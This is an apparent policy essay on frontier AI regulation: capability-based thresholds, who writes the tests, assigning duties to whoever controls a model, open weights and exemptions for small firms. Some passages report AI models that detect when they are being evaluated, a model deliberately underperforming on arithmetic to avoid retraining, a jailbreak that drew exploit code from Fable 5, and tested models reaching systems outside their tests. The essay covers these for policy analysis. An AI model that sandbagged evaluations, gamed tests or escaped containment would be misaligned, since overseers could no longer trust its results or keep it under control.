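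The best evidence on biological risk comes from a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they asked 153 novices to carry out laboratory tasks that together resemble part of the work of building a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet.

The AI models made no clear difference to whether people finished the core tasks. With AI, 5.2% finished them, compared with 6.6% without, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In a later analysis, success on a typical task was estimated to be about 1.4 times as likely with AI (95% range 0.74 to 2.62).

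With a range that wide, a regulator couldn't tell whether a model met the sample clause's twofold threshold. The model might make people less successful, or it might more than double their chances. With completion rates this low, a trial would need more than 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 5% to 10%. Few start-ups could pay for such a trial, and several new models might appear before it ended. The models in the completed trial were already old when its results came out.

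The trial also shows the risk of relying on written tests. AI models had done well on biology questions before it began, but using them gave no large advantage in the laboratory. A cheap written test may therefore flag many models that give little practical help. The trial doesn't establish that newer models are equally harmless, since they may be better at guiding a novice through the practical steps.

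Some models can also tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models a mix of test transcripts and real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

A capability threshold can miss a dangerous model if the model performs worse on tests because of what a good result would lead to. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read a document saying that a high arithmetic score would trigger retraining to remove that skill. It then got 34% of the arithmetic questions right, compared with 99% when the document gave it a reason to do well. A legal threshold also attaches consequences to high scores. Testers can make underperformance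 harder by training a copy of the model to do well on similar tasks, but this requires much deeper access than an ordinary customer has.

Safeguards can also prevent a test from measuring a model's full capabilities. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts and passed others to the weaker Opus 4.8. On the ProgramBench benchmark, this happened every time. A law that requires outside testing should therefore give testers access to a version without safeguards, under strict security rules.

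Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy say in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is no settled science of frontier assessment. They would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, because a one-off test result is unreliable for a system that keeps changing. They are probably right about that, but monitoring and certification are mostly fixed costs, which are harder for small companies to bear. Their proposal would therefore bring back some of the disadvantage that a one-off test avoids.

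Tests will often be inconclusive, so the law has to specify what happens when they are. If developers must prove that their models are harmless, small companies may never be able to do so, but if the regulator must prove danger, some dangerous models will be allowed. A sensible compromise is to require temporary precautions, such as protecting the weights and monitoring use, that expire on a fixed date unless the regulator produces stronger evidence of danger.

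### Scaling, retesting and lifting the duties

Duties should match the test result. A developer whose model passes the screening test might only have to keep the result on file. One whose model gives substantial help to novices would also have to protect it against misuse and theft, and report incidents. Only the most dangerous level would require an independent assessor and limits on who can use the model. Duties should also depend on the type of danger, since blocking requests from the public does not reduce the risk that a model evades its developer's control.

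The law also needs a trigger for retesting. A good starting point is the set of conditions under which Anthropic would require a new system card (a published description of a model's abilities and risks). A developer would need a new card if its model is materially more capable than its predecessors in a listed risk area, or if it releases a comparable model with materially weaker safeguards. The regulator could add a short yearly retest, because users find better ways of using a model even when its weights stay the same.

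The last drafting step is to decide when duties end. Once anyone can get the same help elsewhere, restricting one more supplier does little for safety, so a newcomer shouldn't have to pay for the precautions. The law could lift duties when the regulator finds that several unrestricted sources offer the capability. The regulator would still use the fixed baseline date to decide whether a model is dangerous, and would use current availability only to decide whether the duty still serves a purpose.

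A company could exploit a loophole by publishing the weights of its own dangerous model and then arguing that the capability had become commonplace. To prevent this, the regulator should ignore any source of the capability that the company controls or released in breach of the law. It could also keep incident reporting in force, since a widely available capability may still do harm.

### The Fable 5 dispute

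The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June 2026 depended partly on what other models could already do. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that got around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government imposed export controls on both models on 12 June.

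Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that every model Anthropic tested, including its own small model, Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new. Measured against a baseline fixed in 2023, all of these models might still count as dangerous, but the government would have had little reason to withdraw just one.

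This account comes from a company that had just lost access to its customers, so it deserves some caution. Matching the flaws in one report doesn't show what a skilled attacker could have obtained with the same technique, and Anthropic itself says the underlying model is better at finding and exploiting flaws than almost any human. The company replies that the jailbreak exposed none of those special abilities. On the day of the order, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government's letter gave no details of its concern, which made the claim hard for anyone else to judge.

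The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often, which inconveniences customers to guard against a jailbreak that may have added no risk.

Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how far they take a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easily someone can turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to discover. A legislature could use similar criteria. It should also require the government to name the capability, the baseline and the evidence when it blocks a model. Anthropic accepts that the government should have the power to block models, provided a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. A short emergency order could come first if the danger were immediate.

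### The five developers again

Suppose the tests find that A's and B's models give dangerous help with cyberattacks, and that C's model gives dangerous help with biology. D's fine-tuned model passes the screening test. The screening test flags E's model, but the full test finds it harmless.

| Developer | What it must do | Change from SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A | All duties | Little change |
| B | All duties | Much heavier |
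| C | All duties | Newly covered |
| D | Screening, and retests after major changes | Small new cost |
| E | Screening, a full test, and retests after major changes | New cost, but no lasting duties |

Developers of large, harmless models benefit most from this rule. If the EU adopted it, E would be free of its current duties, and so would a giant company with a harmless model. That may annoy people who want the rule to restrain big business.

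B loses the lighter treatment it gets under SB 53, but it can probably afford the illustrative duty of $20 million a year. C cannot, because the annual cost would be nearly six times the cost of training its model. C would have to remove the dangerous ability, perhaps by leaving some biology out of the training data, or give up on the model. A capability-based threshold can therefore shut out a small company that a size-based one would exempt. In C's case, that exclusion is a good reason to have the rule, because the model has a dangerous ability.

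If the open-weight model D started from were dangerous, both D and the original developer might be able to address the danger, and the law would have to specify who must act.

### Who writes the test

Whoever writes the test in effect decides which companies have duties. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed that a new American standards body write it. He based the idea on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. The industry funds FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it.

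Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, suggests that the body choose a set of benchmarks and update them regularly. A model that scored high enough would count as "Frontier-class", whether it was American or foreign, open or closed. At first, developers would volunteer such models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the process proved effective, a model would have to pass the review before its developer could offer it in the US. Industry would provide most of the body's funding, but the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

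Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities. This would spare many entrants, but probably also C, because a model would be tested for danger only if its benchmark scores first showed that it was advanced. If the body raised the benchmarks as the leading models improved, older models could also escape review while their dangerous abilities remained rare.

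Kahn reports that the proposal won praise from people who run large technology companies, including Elon Musk, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Even David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser who generally opposes regulation, saw merit in it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares the proposal with rival plans and shows how far the leading labs already agreed on outside testing. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power from the start to block releases, and Altman wanted an international forum led by the US. Axios also pointed out that these companies already have the lawyers and security teams to get through certification, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

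FINRA's record gives critics some support. It labelled no brokerages as high-risk in the first year after it gained the power to do so, though at least 13 qualified according to SLCG, a consultancy cited by Kahn that works with firms involved in securities litigation. A former FINRA enforcement chief said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. A lenient AI body would be bad for safety, and if its fines were fixed amounts, they would also hurt small developers most. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary reviews, but wanted independent audits of whether companies met the standards and a precise plan for making the reviews mandatory.

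Nguyen and colleagues compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. They would let AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, but no industry money could fund decisions about what counts as "safe". Institutions committed to the public interest would run the tests, and companies would have to guarantee both funding and access so that they couldn't quietly withdraw them. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), published two weeks before Hassabis's essay, urged governments to include civil society in writing AI standards.

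Industry money could let incumbents bias a test in their favor, either by making it easy enough that they all pass or by basing its requirements on procedures that they have and a newcomer does not. Hassabis would have the tests developed with the leading labs at first, and later have the body write secret tests of its own. Until then, newcomers would take tests that their competitors had helped to write.

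The government has since left more of the work to the companies. In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, cites a report in The Information that the body would have no government oversight and might launch by early 2027. The labs had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order lacked support within the administration.

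*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the same report by 李, adds that the new authority would set the standards for which models need evaluation. Meta and many open-source developers would probably not be in the first round. Some people in the industry fear that the authority could become a barrier to entry and leave open-source developers with little say in the rules.

The federal government's arrangements don't provide a shared test either. In September six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. At a meeting in early December they promised to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), in which the Russian state outlet Sputnik quotes the White House statement. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's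 AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to win rules that create an anti-competitive "moat". His warning applies at least as well to a private body whose founders decide which models to examine.

A legislature could avoid much of this problem by having a public body define the capability and set the level that triggers duties. Private testers could then compete to measure the capability. The testing methods should be public even if the questions stay secret, so that an entrant can prepare and challenge a result it thinks is wrong.

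### Does this avoid entrenchment?

A capability-based threshold avoids the unfairness of imposing duties on a company merely because its harmless model is large. It also gives incumbents no permanent advantage, since an incumbent with a dangerous model has the same duties as a newcomer with one. Anthropic's framework includes a similar principle, that an agency should hold equally capable models to the same standards.

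Public funding would cover the tests but not the fixed costs of the duties that follow a bad result, so the same duties can still be harder for small developers to meet than for large ones.

A developer may also discover a dangerous ability, and the duties that come with it, only after paying for the training run. Investors in B would have to allow for this risk before funding it. The uncertainty is tolerable if the worst outcome is a $20 million duty, but B could lose the whole model if its release is banned. A lab must also spend some money on security before any test, because it has to protect its weights before it knows whether they are worth stealing.

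Vague wording makes this problem worse. In November 2026 Australia's government announced mandatory duties for frontier AI companies. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the announcement described frontier AI as the most sophisticated models "at the cutting edge of current technological capability" and left the thresholds to be set later. A company with a large legal department can argue about whether it is at the cutting edge, while a start-up may have to comply just in case or stay out of the country. The phrase "significantly help" in Anthropic's levels would have the same weakness in a statute that did not define it.

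In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic could afford to test rival models and negotiate for over two weeks while its older models stayed on sale. A start-up with only one model might not have survived long enough to prove its point. A capability rule without a clear test or a deadline for decisions can therefore entrench incumbents more than a predictable compute threshold does.

Foreign open-weight models are the hardest to regulate. Hassabis would require them to pass before their developers could deploy them in the US, but ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questions why foreign companies would submit to American approval when market access is the only incentive. A developer that gives its model away may not care about that market, and it can't recall copies already downloaded. Kahn adds that market access would give no leverage over a foreign government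 that builds a model for its own military. If the rule binds domestic start-ups but not these models, it will put the start-ups at a disadvantage and leave much of the danger in place. Duties that lapse when a capability becomes commonplace would at least limit how long that disadvantage lasts.

### Compute first, capability second

The best compromise is to use compute to decide which models developers must test, and capability to decide what they must do afterwards. This is close to what Heim and Koessler recommended, and the Frontier Model Forum also says that compute thresholds are at best an initial filter. Anthropic's framework says only that a capability threshold may make sense later, if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

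Under this rule, a developer would have to screen any model above 10^25 FLOP. If the screening test flagged the model, the developer would take precautions while an independent tester examined it fully. The developer of a harmless model would only have to retest it after major changes. If the model were dangerous, its developer would take on the duties for that capability level until the regulator found that the capability had become commonplace. The regulator could also order a test of a smaller model if it had credible evidence of danger.

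Screening models would currently cost very little. CSIS counted about 18 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in May 2026, so screening all of them at $10,000 each would cost about $180,000. If all 18 were harmless, a screening test that is right 90% of the time would still send about two of them for a full test.

A, B and E would have to screen their models. So would D, if the law counts the compute behind the open-weight model it adapted. C would not have to unless someone noticed what its model could do and told the regulator. This gap is the main weakness of the compromise, and it will get worse as training becomes more efficient. A lower filter for models trained mainly on biological data would not help, because C's model is general. A regulator that buys and tests a sample of small models might find some models like C's, at no cost to their developers.

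An entrant's remaining costs depend mostly on whether its model is dangerous. If the model is harmless, the entrant pays $10,000 for screening and has a 10% chance of needing a full test, so its expected cost is about $210,000 if it pays for both. If public funding covers the full test, the entrant pays only the $10,000, but it still spends some staff time and may face a delay. If the model is dangerous, the entrant has the same fixed duties as an incumbent and less revenue to pay for them. Subsidised security and shared testing tools could reduce that burden, but exempting the entrant would leave people exposed to a model that has already failed the test.

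## Assigning duties to whoever controls the system

A capability test can show that a model is dangerous, but the law also has to name a company that must act and can be fined if it doesn't. The choice is obvious if one lab trains the model, keeps it and sells access to it. It is harder when a second company fine-tunes the model, a third runs it and a customer connects it to other software, because each can prevent only some of the harms.

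One answer is to assign each duty to whoever controls the AI system, meaning whoever has the practical power to change, secure, run, restrict or withdraw it. Several companies can hold some of that power at once, so a drafter needs to separate these powers when assigning duties.

### Five powers over a model

| Power | Who usually has it | Duties the holder can perform | What the holder can't do alone |
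|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | AI lab | Test for dangerous capabilities; leave dangerous material out of the training data; build in safeguards | See how every customer will use the model |
| Holding its weights | Lab, cloud company or anyone with a copy | Prevent theft; decide who gets a copy | Recall copies that others already have |
| Modifying it | Lab or start-up | Test what the change added or removed; document the change | Check how the original developer trained it |
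| Running it for others | Lab or cloud company | Keep logs; look for misuse; suspend a customer | Judge whether each use suits its setting |
| Connecting it to tools | Customer, software company or tester | Limit what the model can reach; require human approval; report accidents | Inspect the original training |

LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for legislators, recommends regulating companies by the roles they play, whatever their structure. Google, for example, is a cloud provider, a source of training data, a model developer and a seller of applications, so it would have the duties of each role.

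Under a principle of tort law, if two companies could both prevent a harm, responsibility should go to the one that can do so at lower cost. LawAI warns that people often disagree about who that is. If a chatbot gives false medical advice, the developer could have trained it to be more cautious, the company offering it could have added warnings, and the user could have checked the advice. A statute that lists the duties attached to each power over the system would settle some of these disputes before anyone is hurt.

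### A model in a hospital

Suppose a large lab trains a model that could give dangerous help with biology, and builds in safeguards against this. A start-up fine-tunes the model to summarise doctors' notes. A cloud company runs the fine-tuned model, and a hospital connects it to patients' records.

The table compares three ways of assigning the duties. The costs are invented yearly figures for this product. They are based on 200 start-ups adapting the lab's model, so a $2 million test of the original model comes to $10,000 per start-up.

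| Job | All duties on the lab | All duties on the start-up | Duties follow control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the original model | $10,000 | $2 million | $10,000 (lab) |
| Test the fine-tuned version | $400,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 (start-up) |
| Secure the servers and look for misuse | $300,000 | $300,000 | $50,000 (cloud company) |
| Limit the model's access to hospital systems and check its summaries | Nobody does it | Nobody does it | $100,000 (hospital) |
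| Total | $710,000 | $2.5 million | $360,000 |

If every duty fell on the lab, it would have to test clinical software without knowing much about hospitals. It would probably charge start-ups more, or stop letting small ones fine-tune its model. A hospital could connect the model to its prescribing system without having to check whether that was safe.

A company that can't perform a duty may withdraw its product. The government's June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's newest models applied only to foreign nationals. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Anthropic cut off everyone because it had no way to verify users' nationality in real time.

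Putting every duty on the start-up is worse for competition. A start-up with $5 million in revenue would spend half of it on compliance, and 200 start-ups would spend $400 million testing the same original model. They would still know less about it than the lab, because they couldn't see how the lab had trained it. If one of them found a serious flaw, the lab might be the only one able to fix it.

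When duties follow control, the start-up pays $200,000, or 4% of its revenue, plus whatever the lab and the cloud company add to their prices. The main danger is that each company assumes another has dealt with a problem. The law should therefore require the lab to tell the start-up its test results and the model's known weaknesses, and require the start-up to tell the cloud company and the hospital what it has changed. The cloud company and the hospital would report errors and misuse to the start-up, which would pass the reports on to the lab.

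### How a weak rule can reduce safety

Costs are only part of the problem, because a duty on one company can change how much another one does. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, studied this with a mathematical model of a general-purpose developer and a specialist that adapts its technology. In the hospital case these would be the lab and the start-up. The model has four steps:

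1. A regulator announces a safety floor, which is a minimum level of safety, for the lab, the start-up or both.
2. The lab decides how much to invest in safety and in performance.
3. The start-up sees what the lab has done and adds to it. Its floor applies to the finished product, including the lab's contribution.
4. The product earns more if it is safer or performs better, and the two companies split the revenue. If either refuses to take part, both get nothing.

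In the simplest example, two companies split the revenue equally, and each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue. Adding an amount *x* of safety costs a company *x*² and earns it *x*/2, so its profit is highest when *x* is 0.25. With no regulation, both companies add 0.25 and the product's safety is 0.5.

Now suppose the regulator sets a floor of 0.4 for the start-up only, which is below the product's current safety level. The lab can now stop spending on safety and rely on the start-up to reach 0.4 alone. The lab loses 0.05 in revenue because the product is less safe, but saves the 0.0625 it was spending. Without the floor, stopping would have lost the lab money, because the start-up would have added only 0.25 and the lab's revenue would have fallen by 0.125.

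The table applies the same formulas to two other rules. Profits include each company's investment in performance, which doesn't change.

| Safety floor | Lab adds | Start-up adds | Final safety | Lab's profit | Start-up's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.40 for the start-up | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.388 | 0.228 |
| 0.30 for the lab | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.373 | 0.400 |
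| 0.30 for the lab and 0.60 for the start-up | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.398 | 0.398 |

The weak floor would harm entrants and patients even if a legislator chose it to protect them. It makes the product less safe, cuts the start-up's profit by 39% and raises the lab's by about 3%.

In this example, the rule makes the product less safe than it would be without regulation if the start-up's floor is between 0.375 and 0.5. Below 0.375, the lab earns more by continuing to invest. Between 0.5 and 0.75, the product is safer than it would be without regulation, but the start-up does all the safety work. Above 0.75, the start-up would lose money unless the lab invested more, so the lab can no longer leave all the safety work to the start-up.

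Both companies earn more when suitable minimum safety standards apply to both. They would prefer to agree on a safer product from the start, but the start-up moves last and would profit from doing less than it promised. The lab knows this, so it also does less unless regulation makes the start-up's promise believable.

Laufer and colleagues prove that at least one weak floor backfires whenever costs follow this kind of quadratic formula and both companies would invest in safety and performance without regulation. In nearly 50,000 simulated games where the companies negotiated how to split the revenue, some rules still backfired under each of the three bargaining methods the researchers tried.

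The model makes several simplifying assumptions. The proofs cover one lab and one start-up, so no competing lab can win customers by offering a safer AI model. Safety is represented by a single number, which lets one kind of safety offset another. In a real hospital, accurate summaries would not make up for an AI model that helps someone build a weapon. The regulator can measure safety perfectly, and compliance has no fixed costs. The start-up can only add safety, although Laufer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that fine-tuning can reduce it.

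Laufer himself wrote in Fast Company Middle East that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law. The model is a reason to be suspicious of rules that apply only to the companies using AI, especially undemanding rules, but it is not much of an objection to SB 53, which puts its duties on the lab.

### Open-weight models

A developer that sells access to its model can update the safeguards or cut off a customer. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can't do either for the copies people download, so any duty that depends on its control has to apply before release.

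The developer can test the model and withhold the weights if the result is bad. The test should include trying to remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, because anyone who downloads the weights can try the same thing. If the model is harmless, the developer should be free to publish it without having to supervise strangers who use it. The developer could still offer a dangerous model as a hosted service with monitoring.

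A law could instead put the duties on hosts and users. Cloud companies could carry out some of these duties. LawAI notes that they already measure each customer's computing use for billing and can cut off a customer immediately. But closer monitoring could expose customers' trade secrets, and officials could use a cutoff power against companies they dislike. A duty on hosts also doesn't cover anyone who runs the model on their own chips. Criminal law applies to that person, but it may not help until after an attack.

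The best-known argument for regulating use instead of development comes from Howard (2023), written during the early debate over licensing. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* argued that a licence would force newcomers to ask permission before building anything as good as the leading models, and that the licensing board would be a tempting target for capture. Howard also thought restricting access to weights would give a few companies too much power. People with the weights can study and adapt a model in ways that customers of a hosted service can't. He preferred to let many people, including the experts who defend against attacks, use powerful models.

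Open weights are also the cheapest way for many developers to enter the market. Developer D in the earlier comparison fine-tuned an open-weight model with 10^24 operations, which would cost about $700,000 at the 2024 prices in Heim and Koessler's paper. Training the original model, at 2 × 10^26 operations, would have cost about $140 million at the same prices. If the original developer had kept the weights private, D would have had to spend that much or rent a model from an incumbent that could raise the price or cut D off. A release duty that discouraged developers from publishing weights could therefore protect incumbents even if no start-up ever had to comply with it.

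How much a duty would discourage developers from publishing their weights depends on what it requires. A $2 million test adds 1.4% to the $140 million cost of training, which is unlikely to change a developer's decision. Unlimited liability for what strangers do with the weights might well change it, and so might a duty to shut down modified copies, which a developer can't do once the weights are public. California's failed SB 1047 included a shutdown duty that covered modified copies, and CSIS reports that this duty was one of the bill's most controversial provisions. None of the newer state bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes a shutdown duty.

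The stronger case is for a limited duty before release, with public money paying for the full test if the model proves harmless. Entrants could still use most open-weight models. Losing access to the dangerous ones would hurt some start-ups, but duties on hosts and users can't substitute for a duty before release, because nobody can reverse the release of a model's weights.

If someone discovers a danger after release, the developer can still warn the public and stop distributing the weights, and hosts can stop running the model. The July text of the FRONTIER Act in the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Commerce Secretary issue an emergency order against a developer whose model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would normally extend to modified versions and to new models trained largely on the original's outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates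 and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so an unrelated company that had already downloaded the weights would probably not have to obey. The bill might also let the Secretary send a separate order to hosts.

### The 2026 testing incidents

In 2026, AI models being tested reached computer systems outside their tests on several occasions. Some of these incidents arose inside a large lab, while others arose from how an external testing contractor had configured the test.

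A duty that starts at release would come too late to prevent this kind of accident, because the danger came from running a capable model with access to tools. Howard had argued that developing a model can't be harmful, because a model does nothing until someone uses it. The incidents don't strictly refute him, since testing a model with tools is a way of using it, but they mean that a law on use has to apply inside the lab as well.

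Company size is a poor guide to who should have these duties. A threshold based on training compute or revenue would miss a ten-person contractor that has never trained a model, even though the contractor decides which systems a model can reach while it is being tested.

The contractor should have to isolate the test from real systems, keep logs and have someone available who can stop the model. The lab should have to tell the contractor what the model can do and check the configuration before giving access. These duties cost little compared with a full capability test. Much heavier duties could drive small testing firms out of business, making assessors even scarcer for start-ups. A government could reduce the cost by publishing a standard configuration or providing a secure place to run tests.

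Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, sending a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so the developer need not publish a transparency report first. That makes sense, since the report is supposed to contain test results. The bill's rules on internal use and incidents also apply before release. However, the 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident starts only when the developer learns enough to believe one has occurred, and the bill sets no deadline for a contractor to tell the developer. A contractor, like any member of the public, could voluntarily report to the government. But drafters should require contractors to notify both the developer and the government within a day.

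### Rules for those who modify models

Suppose the lab in the hospital case used 2 × 10^26 operations to train its model, and the start-up used 10^22 to fine-tune it. Current and proposed laws treat the start-up differently.

| Law | When a modifier takes on a developer's duties | The start-up |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Generally when the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute | Not a new provider of the model |
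| FRONTIER Act, July text | Unclear if the company did only the modification | Possibly in the bottom tier |
| California, New York and Illinois | No separate rule for modifiers; the duties fall on frontier developers, and in Illinois also on outside auditors | Not covered |

The EU's rule is easy to apply and spares most small companies. But a third of the original compute would be about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $47 million at 2024 prices, and fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards for far less. The rule therefore measures how much compute the modifier used, which is a poor guide to whether the modified model is more dangerous. CSIS describes the EU's duties for fine-tuners as light transparency obligations.

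The FRONTIER Act has the opposite problem, because its measure of a model's compute includes the original training run. If a court decided that the start-up had "trained" the fine-tuned model, the start-up would be a frontier developer, even though it did only 0.005% of the computing. The bottom tier's duties are fairly light, but hundreds of small companies could be unsure whether those duties applied to them.

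The bill does better when a developer changes how it offers its own model. If releasing the weights or letting customers fine-tune the model calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, the change counts as a "substantial modification" and the developer has to publish a new transparency report. The duty therefore applies to the decision that creates the risk, even if the change takes little computing power.

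The bill could also leave a gap between federal and state law. It would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties for catastrophic risks on AI developers, defined for this purpose as anyone who builds, trains or owns a model. That probably includes the start-up. States could still regulate companies that only deploy AI, such as the hospital. States might therefore be unable to impose such duties on a start-up that removed a model's safeguards, even though the federal duties did not clearly apply to it.

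A clause based on control could read:

> A person who modifies a covered model is responsible for any dangerous capability the modification adds and any safeguard it weakens. The original developer remains responsible for the capabilities and safeguards the model had when the developer supplied it.

Under this clause, the start-up would check whether fine-tuning had weakened the biology safeguards, using the lab's results for comparison. It would not have to repeat the original $2 million test. D would have the same duty whether its revenue was $200 billion or zero.

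### Control through contracts and affiliates

Companies can arrange for safety duties to fall on whichever company has little control over the system. A lab's terms of service might make the start-up "solely responsible" for safety, even though only the lab can change the original model. A law can let companies agree on who pays but forbid them to sign away a duty that goes with a power they keep. The U.S. House of Representatives bill has a similar rule for its licensed verifiers, who may subcontract part of an assessment but stay fully responsible for the result. The subcontractor must follow the same rules as the verifier. This approach would also suit a lab that hires an outside tester.

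A company can also hide control by splitting the work among subsidiaries, for example by training a model in one, keeping the weights in another and selling access through a third. The usual answer is to count affiliates together, as the bill does for its revenue and spending tests. But its definition of an affiliate covers only companies that control one another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a parent that owns a subsidiary directly, which is the most common arrangement. A court might reject such an odd reading, but Congress could remove the doubt by writing "directly or through an intermediary".

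Control without ownership is harder to spot. Suppose a large lab lends a start-up $50 million, supplies all its chips and has the right to veto any release. The lab owns no shares, so the start-up looks like an independent small company. The bill would require large private developers to name anyone who owns 5% or more of them, but that would not reveal this loan. A law could require companies to disclose contracts that let someone else block a release, change the weights or replace the managers. It could then presume that anyone with such a power shares control, unless the company proves otherwise.

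The presumption should have limits. A cloud company can switch off any customer, but it may not be able to test the customer's model. If it were responsible for everything it hosted, it might refuse small developers and keep only the famous ones. Its power to switch a customer off should bring only the duty to do so when it has good evidence of danger or receives a lawful order.

A lab that must prevent misuse could use that duty as an excuse to cut off access for a start-up that competes with it. The law should make the lab give its reasons and treat similar customers alike, and should let the start-up appeal quickly to someone outside the lab. In an emergency, the lab could suspend access first and explain within a few days.

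## Limiting exemptions for small firms and for incumbents

A legislature that assigns each duty to whoever controls the system can still exempt some of those companies. An exemption for a company's early years makes it cheaper to start competing. An exemption for companies or products already on the market puts later entrants at a disadvantage, because they bear a cost that incumbents escape. Politicians may describe either one as cutting red tape, so telling them apart requires checking who qualifies and for how long.

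### Helping newcomers without ignoring danger

California's SB 53 exempts developers with $500 million or less in revenue from most of its duties. This makes sense for harms that grow with the number of customers. If a model gives dangerous advice to one user in a million, a company with 100 million users should expect about 100 cases, while one with 10,000 users will probably have none. The exemption makes less sense for weapons, because a single user can be enough to cause great harm. Developer C, the small lab whose distilled model gives dangerous help with biology, would stay exempt however dangerous its model was.

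A law can cut small companies' costs without excusing them from safety work. The EU AI Act does this for high-risk uses, such as hiring software, by letting small companies simplify their technical documentation and by capping their fines at a lower level. For most breaches of the high-risk rules, a large company faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a small company, the cap is whichever is lower, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million could owe at most €300,000. Simpler paperwork does the public little harm, but the low fine is harder to defend for a model that could help start an epidemic. A regulator would also need the power to stop such a model's release.

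Governments can pay for capability tests and for some of what a small lab needs afterwards, such as secure storage for its model weights. This uses taxpayers' money but keeps the duty in place. An exemption avoids that spending but leaves other people exposed to more risk.

Duties can also start at different times. A newcomer could publish a short safety framework with its first covered model and hire an auditor two years later. Testing for dangerous capabilities and protecting the weights can't wait, since a thief could steal the model in its first week. The two years should run from the first covered model released by the developer or any of its affiliates. Otherwise, a large developer could launch each model through a new subsidiary and get another two years.

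Whatever relief a law offers, it should end at a set level of danger. A clause might read:

> A developer with less than $50 million in yearly revenue may use the simplified forms, and has two years from its first covered model to hire an auditor. Neither concession applies to a model with a covered dangerous capability.

C would get neither concession, because the relief is meant for companies that pose little danger.

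### What permanence is worth

A saving of $20 million a year is worth much more if it lasts. Money due later is worth less today, because a company could invest money it has now. At a discount rate of 10%, $20 million due in one year is worth about $18 million today, and the same amount due in ten years is worth less than $8 million. If *S* is the yearly saving, *r* the discount rate and *T* the number of years, an exemption is worth:

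*V* = (*S*/*r*) × (1 − 1/(1 + *r*)^*T*)

A permanent exemption is worth *S*/*r*, or $200 million, and a three-year exemption is worth about $50 million. If the company can renew the three-year exemption, its value depends on how likely renewal is.

| Exemption saving $20 million a year | Value today |
|---|---|
| Three years, no renewal | $50 million |
| Three years, with a 50% chance of each renewal | $80 million |
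| Three years, with a 90% chance of each renewal | $154 million |
| Permanent | $200 million |

An expiry date achieves little if officials renew almost every exemption. A company with a 90% chance of renewal keeps more than three-quarters of the value of a permanent exemption.

Ryan estimated that new rules raised the cost of entering the cement industry by 22%. If an AI lab needs $1 billion to enter the market, a permanent duty that costs $200 million raises its entry cost by 20%. An incumbent with a permanent exemption from that duty would have roughly the same protection from newcomers as the cement producers had.

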